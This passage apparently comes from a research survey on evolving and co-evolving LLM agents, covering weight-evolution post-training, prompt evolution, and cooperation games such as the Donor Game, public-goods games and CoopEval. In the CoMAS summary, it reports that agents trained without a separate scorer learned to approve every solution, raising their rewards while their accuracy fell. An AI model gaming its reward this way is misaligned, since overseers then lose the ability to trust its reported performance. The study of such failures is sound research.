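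An agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even in the first market, and had to write fewer than 100 tokens in the second. The third row of the table shows a control in which the program replaced two randomly chosen agents per round.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
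| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The agents knew neither the payment rules nor whether their answers were right. Accuracy fell sharply in the second market because selection favoured short answers, which leave out the working. Without selection, accuracy rose. The rise wasn't statistically significant over ten runs, but it suggests that rewording alone may have made prompts more thorough.

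In other experiments, new agents inherit written strategies and revise them. Evolution can also act on program code, a model's weights, or the choice of model. The outcome depends largely on whether the agents share a goal.

### Evolving groups of weights

*Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied cooperative co-evolution to the weights of a single model. Post-training is the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Gradient methods need a lot of memory for this, especially when the model works through long tasks with tools. Evolution needs much less because it only has to run the model and score the result.

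Standard evolution strategies make random changes to all the weights at once. Wang and colleagues' method, CoPES, splits them up. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program randomly divides the weights into four groups of equal size.
2. For each group, it tries ten versions of the model, each with different random changes to that group's weights. The other weights stay as they are.
3. All 40 versions attempt the same 64 problems, and each receives its average reward.
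4. The program subtracts the mean of all 40 rewards from each one and divides the result by their standard deviation.
5. It moves each group's weights towards the changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below, updating all four groups together.

If εᵢ is the random change in version *i* and *r̂*ᵢ its rescaled reward, the update for one group is

new weights = old weights + α × (*r̂*₁ε₁ + … + *r̂*₁₀ε₁₀) / 10

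where α sets the step size. Rescaling all the rewards together preserves differences between the groups. Suppose there are only two groups, with rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 in the first and 0.9 and 0.1 in the second. The rescaled rewards are ±0.34 and ±1.37, so the second group's changes count four times as much. If the program rescaled each group separately, both would get ±1.

The evolving parts are groups of numbers inside one model. They have no roles or behaviour of their own, and the program draws new groups at every step. This is cooperative co-evolution without a team of agents, as in CoERL, which splits up the weights of a smaller network.

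Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, to solve mathematics problems using a search tool and a program that runs Python code. They compared CoPES with standard evolution and two versions of GRPO, a widely used gradient method. One version of GRPO trains all the weights, and the other, LoRA, trains only a small add-on. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after 16 steps. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition, and GSM8K consists of school-level word problems.

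| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GSM8K | MATH test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 17.1 | 35.0 | 9.2 | 59.0 |
| GRPO with LoRA | 28.1 | 40.8 | 47.5 | 79.2 |
| Standard evolution | 31.3 | 44.5 | 46.9 | 80.4 |
| Standard evolution, double step size | 33.3 | 48.4 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| CoPES | 38.4 | 52.8 | 92.6 | 90.2 |
| GRPO on all weights | 44.3 | 58.7 | 94.2 | 91.7 |

On separate validation problems, CoPES achieved 92% of full GRPO's improvement, compared with 67% for standard evolution. CoPES ran on a single 24-gigabyte graphics processor, while GRPO needed eight with 48 gigabytes each. Computing time was similar, at about 69 processor-hours for the evolutionary methods and 79 for GRPO.

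Part of CoPES's gain over standard evolution comes from larger steps. CoPES averages each group's update over 10 versions instead of 40, so less of the random variation cancels out and the whole update is about twice as large. The fairer comparison is with standard evolution at double the step size, which CoPES beats by only 2 to 5 percentage points on the four tests in the table, compared with 7 to 46 points at the normal step size. Using eight groups instead of four gave no further overall improvement.

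CoPES also beat standard evolution on a model with 9 billion weights, and on questions that require combining facts from several documents. These comparisons show that CoPES improves faster early on, but they don't show that it produces a better final model. Standard evolution eventually matched full GRPO on the validation problems, but it took 112 steps and about 481 processor-hours.

### Agents that train one another

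*C-Evolve* (2026) evolves whole prompts on separate "islands". Prompts from different islands form groups that answer by majority vote. A voting score guides selection, so a prompt's value depends on the other prompts in its group. A prompt that is often wrong can still help if its mistakes fall on questions that the others answer correctly.

Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, also use the word "co-evolving", but nothing in their method selects or copies agents. Four copies of a small language model discuss questions in mathematics, programming and science. One agent proposes a solution, another looks for mistakes, and an agent then scores the solution from 1 to 3 in the light of the criticism. If the score is τ, the rewards are

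solver: (τ − 1)/2; critic: (3 − τ)/2

A score of 3 gives the solver a reward of 1 and the critic 0, and a score of 1 does the reverse. The scorer gains nothing from either result and loses a point only if its score is in the wrong format. Agents take the three roles at random, and each updates its own weights using gradients. Their rewards depend on other agents that are also changing, as in co-evolution, but every agent stays in the group however badly it does.

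Training improved an agent working alone only slightly, from 84.0% to 85.4% on GSM8K. The largest gain, from 52.6% to 72.4%, was in AutoGen, where agents work on an answer through conversation. Before training, conversation had made the agents much less accurate than one agent alone, and training closed only part of that gap.

The conflict between solver and critic was essential. When Xue and colleagues removed the separate scoring step, the agents learned to approve every solution. Their rewards rose towards the maximum while their accuracy fell below that of untrained agents. Training two different models together worked better than training two copies of one model.

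### The Donor Game

When agents' interests conflict, selection may favour an agent that lowers the whole group's payoff. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studies this with the Donor Game. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds in changing pairs. One member of each pair decides how much to give, and the other receives twice that amount. If everyone always gave everything, the average would reach 30,720 units. But each donor is better off keeping its units, unless giving makes later partners more generous.

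No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can't give anything back to its donor. But donors see what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. An agent can therefore refuse to give to a stingy recipient without also punishing one that refused only because its own partner was stingy.

Each agent writes a strategy before the first round. After the game, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write their own versions. This continues for ten generations. All 12 agents in a run use the same model, and its weights never change.

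Over five runs per model, average wealth rose across generations only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little lasting improvement, and giving declined with GPT-4o. Two of the five Claude runs also failed. First-generation agents gave an average of 44% and 47% of their units in those two runs, compared with 50% to 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suggest there may be a threshold of initial giving below which agents end up refusing to give to each other, though five runs are too few to establish one.

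The strategies also became more complicated. A typical early Claude strategy began by giving 40% and then followed the average of recent donations. One from the tenth generation began with 62%, weighted three earlier donations differently and gave less to agents that had donated little. It also had a rule to give more in the last 14% of rounds, which could never take effect because agents didn't know when the game would end.

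In another version of the game, donors could pay to punish recipients, who lost twice the amount the donor paid. This option helped Claude's groups, which hardly ever used it, but harmed Gemini's, which used it in 14% of encounters.

Selection may not be the main cause of these trends. In the runs that Vallinder and Hughes examined, Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and GPT-4o's were often less generous. The trends may instead reflect a bias in how each model revises strategies. The experiment had no control like Pilgrim's, with survivors chosen at random, which would show how much selection contributes.

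### Imitation in groups of 64

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each choose an AI assistant and tell it to be either selfish or public-spirited. For each model and attitude, the researchers had the model write 512 strategies in words and turn them into code. The assistants then played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64, seeing only how many members had cooperated in the previous round.

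The three games pose different problems:

- **Public goods.** Each contribution of 1 unit doubles, and the whole group shares the result equally.
- **Collective risk.** Every member receives 2 units if at least half contribute. Those who don't contribute keep 1 more unit, so the best result is for exactly half to contribute.
- **Shared resource.** Members harvest a stock that grows back. If everybody takes the larger amount in the first round, nothing is left.

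After four games, each user compares results with a random other user. If their payoffs, scaled from 0 to 1, are π for the first user and π′ for the other, the first copies the other's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^(π − π′))

This is 50% if they did equally well and 73% at most. A user who switches gets a new strategy from the chosen set, so a model and an instruction spread rather than a particular piece of code. Rare random changes keep all the options available. The table shows averages at the end of 100 runs of 2,000 generations each. Welfare is 0% for the worst possible group result and 100% for the best.

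| Game | Public-spirited users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Public-spirited users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Copying successful users therefore led large groups to poor results in all three games. One reason, in the public goods game, is that a contributor gets back half of the unit it gives in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 of it in a group of 64, although the contribution is worth just as much to the group. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of public-spirited users, whose high payoffs lead others to copy them. This is a weak form of the team selection that helped Waibel's robots.

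Coordination is also hard in the collective risk game. Agents with identical cooperative strategies tend to all contribute, although only half the group needs to, so the extra contributions are wasted. Without communication, the agents can't decide who should hold back.

Selection doesn't always favour aggressive agents. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used an earlier protocol from Willis's group, in which 12 agents play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs and more successful attitudes spread until only one is left. With equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents at the start, the aggressive ones took over in 2–27% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with 33% expected by chance. When two-thirds of the agents were aggressive at the start and 10% of moves went wrong, they took over in 52–77% of runs, compared with 67% expected by chance.

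Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the selection process explains the contrast with Willis's results. Another likely reason is that an agent in a pair can retaliate against a partner that defects, while an agent in an anonymous group of 64 can only stop contributing, which hurts everyone.

In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma on various networks that determined who played whom, while their strategy prompts evolved for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted, whereas the same model had become less generous in the Donor Game. The stability of cooperation depended heavily on the network's structure.

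### Contracts, mediators and reputations

Changing the rules can make cooperation pay even for selfish agents. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models in four games for two or three players, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model to maximise its own points and compared several mechanisms:

- **Repetition** lets the same players meet again and remember earlier moves.
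- **Reputation** changes the partners but shows how each behaved before.
- **Mediation** lets players hand their decision to a mediator whose rules are public.
- **Contracts** let players agree on payments that depend on their actions.

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the players sign a contract that makes a lone defector give the other player 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. A mediator can achieve much the same by acting for the players who delegate to it, cooperating if both do and defecting if only one does. The models had to propose and vote on contracts and mediators themselves.

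Tewolde and colleagues then ran 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, the kind of selection used in Wiegand's infinite-population model, but with a population made up of models instead of actions. In the table, a payoff of 0 is what agents get when everyone defects, and 1 is what they get when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
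| Reputation, partner's own history | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection can destroy cooperation among language models or strengthen it, depending on the rules. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, selection removed the few models that still cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed the models that handled the mechanism badly, and the rest cooperated almost completely.

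Reputation was the weakest mechanism in CoopEval, and longer histories didn't help. The two reputation scores have wide, overlapping margins of error, though, so they don't show that longer histories did harm. In the Donor Game, however, Claude and Gemini did better when they could see three steps back instead of one.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that each of the main mechanisms can support full cooperation as an equilibrium. Where players meet repeatedly, this requires a high enough chance of further rounds. But universal defection remains an equilibrium too, so the agents still have to settle on cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues didn't test large groups. Contracts are a promising remedy for the failures that Willis and colleagues found, but 64 agents would first have to agree on one.

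### Selection among fixed habits

In CoopEval, selection changes how common each model is, but no model learns from losing. The strategies in Willis's study can respond to earlier moves within a game, but only in ways already written into their code. Donor Game agents come closer to learning, because new agents read what worked before. But each agent keeps the strategy it wrote at the start, even if it survives selection.

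In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested how flexible the models themselves are. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below the target of 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability *p*. Reaching the target leaves the group better off on average only if *p* is above one half.

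Four of the five models contributed about 20 units, an equal share of the target, at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, which could only lose them money. Several correctly identified which choice paid more at a given risk, yet their contributions barely changed. Telling them that only their own payoff mattered reduced most of the contributions at zero risk, so this behavior depends partly on the prompt.

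Such habits can look like good teamwork until the agents' partners change. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents contributed exactly 2 per round and always reached the target. Qwen3-235B agents usually contributed 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the last. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

Which habit spreads depends on whom the agents are compared with. Suppose *p* is 0.9, five agents contribute 20 and one contributes 18. The pool is 2 units short, so the five keep 2 units each on average and the sixth keeps 2.2. If these six are the whole population, selection favours the agent that caused the failure. In a larger population, other groups reach the target and their members keep 20 each. Accordingly, selection in Huynh and colleagues' simulations favoured Qwen in a population of six, but Gemini in a population of 30 when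 the risk was moderate or high. Groups had six members in both cases, so a larger population doesn't have the same effect as the larger groups in Willis's study.

A model's behavior in one game is also a poor predictor of its behavior in another. GPT-5.4 Mini produced some of the most cooperative outcomes in Zúñiga Bolívar's paired games, where cooperative agents took over in up to 70% of runs. But in Willis's collective risk game with groups of 64, users who had told the same model to be selfish made up 80% of the final population.
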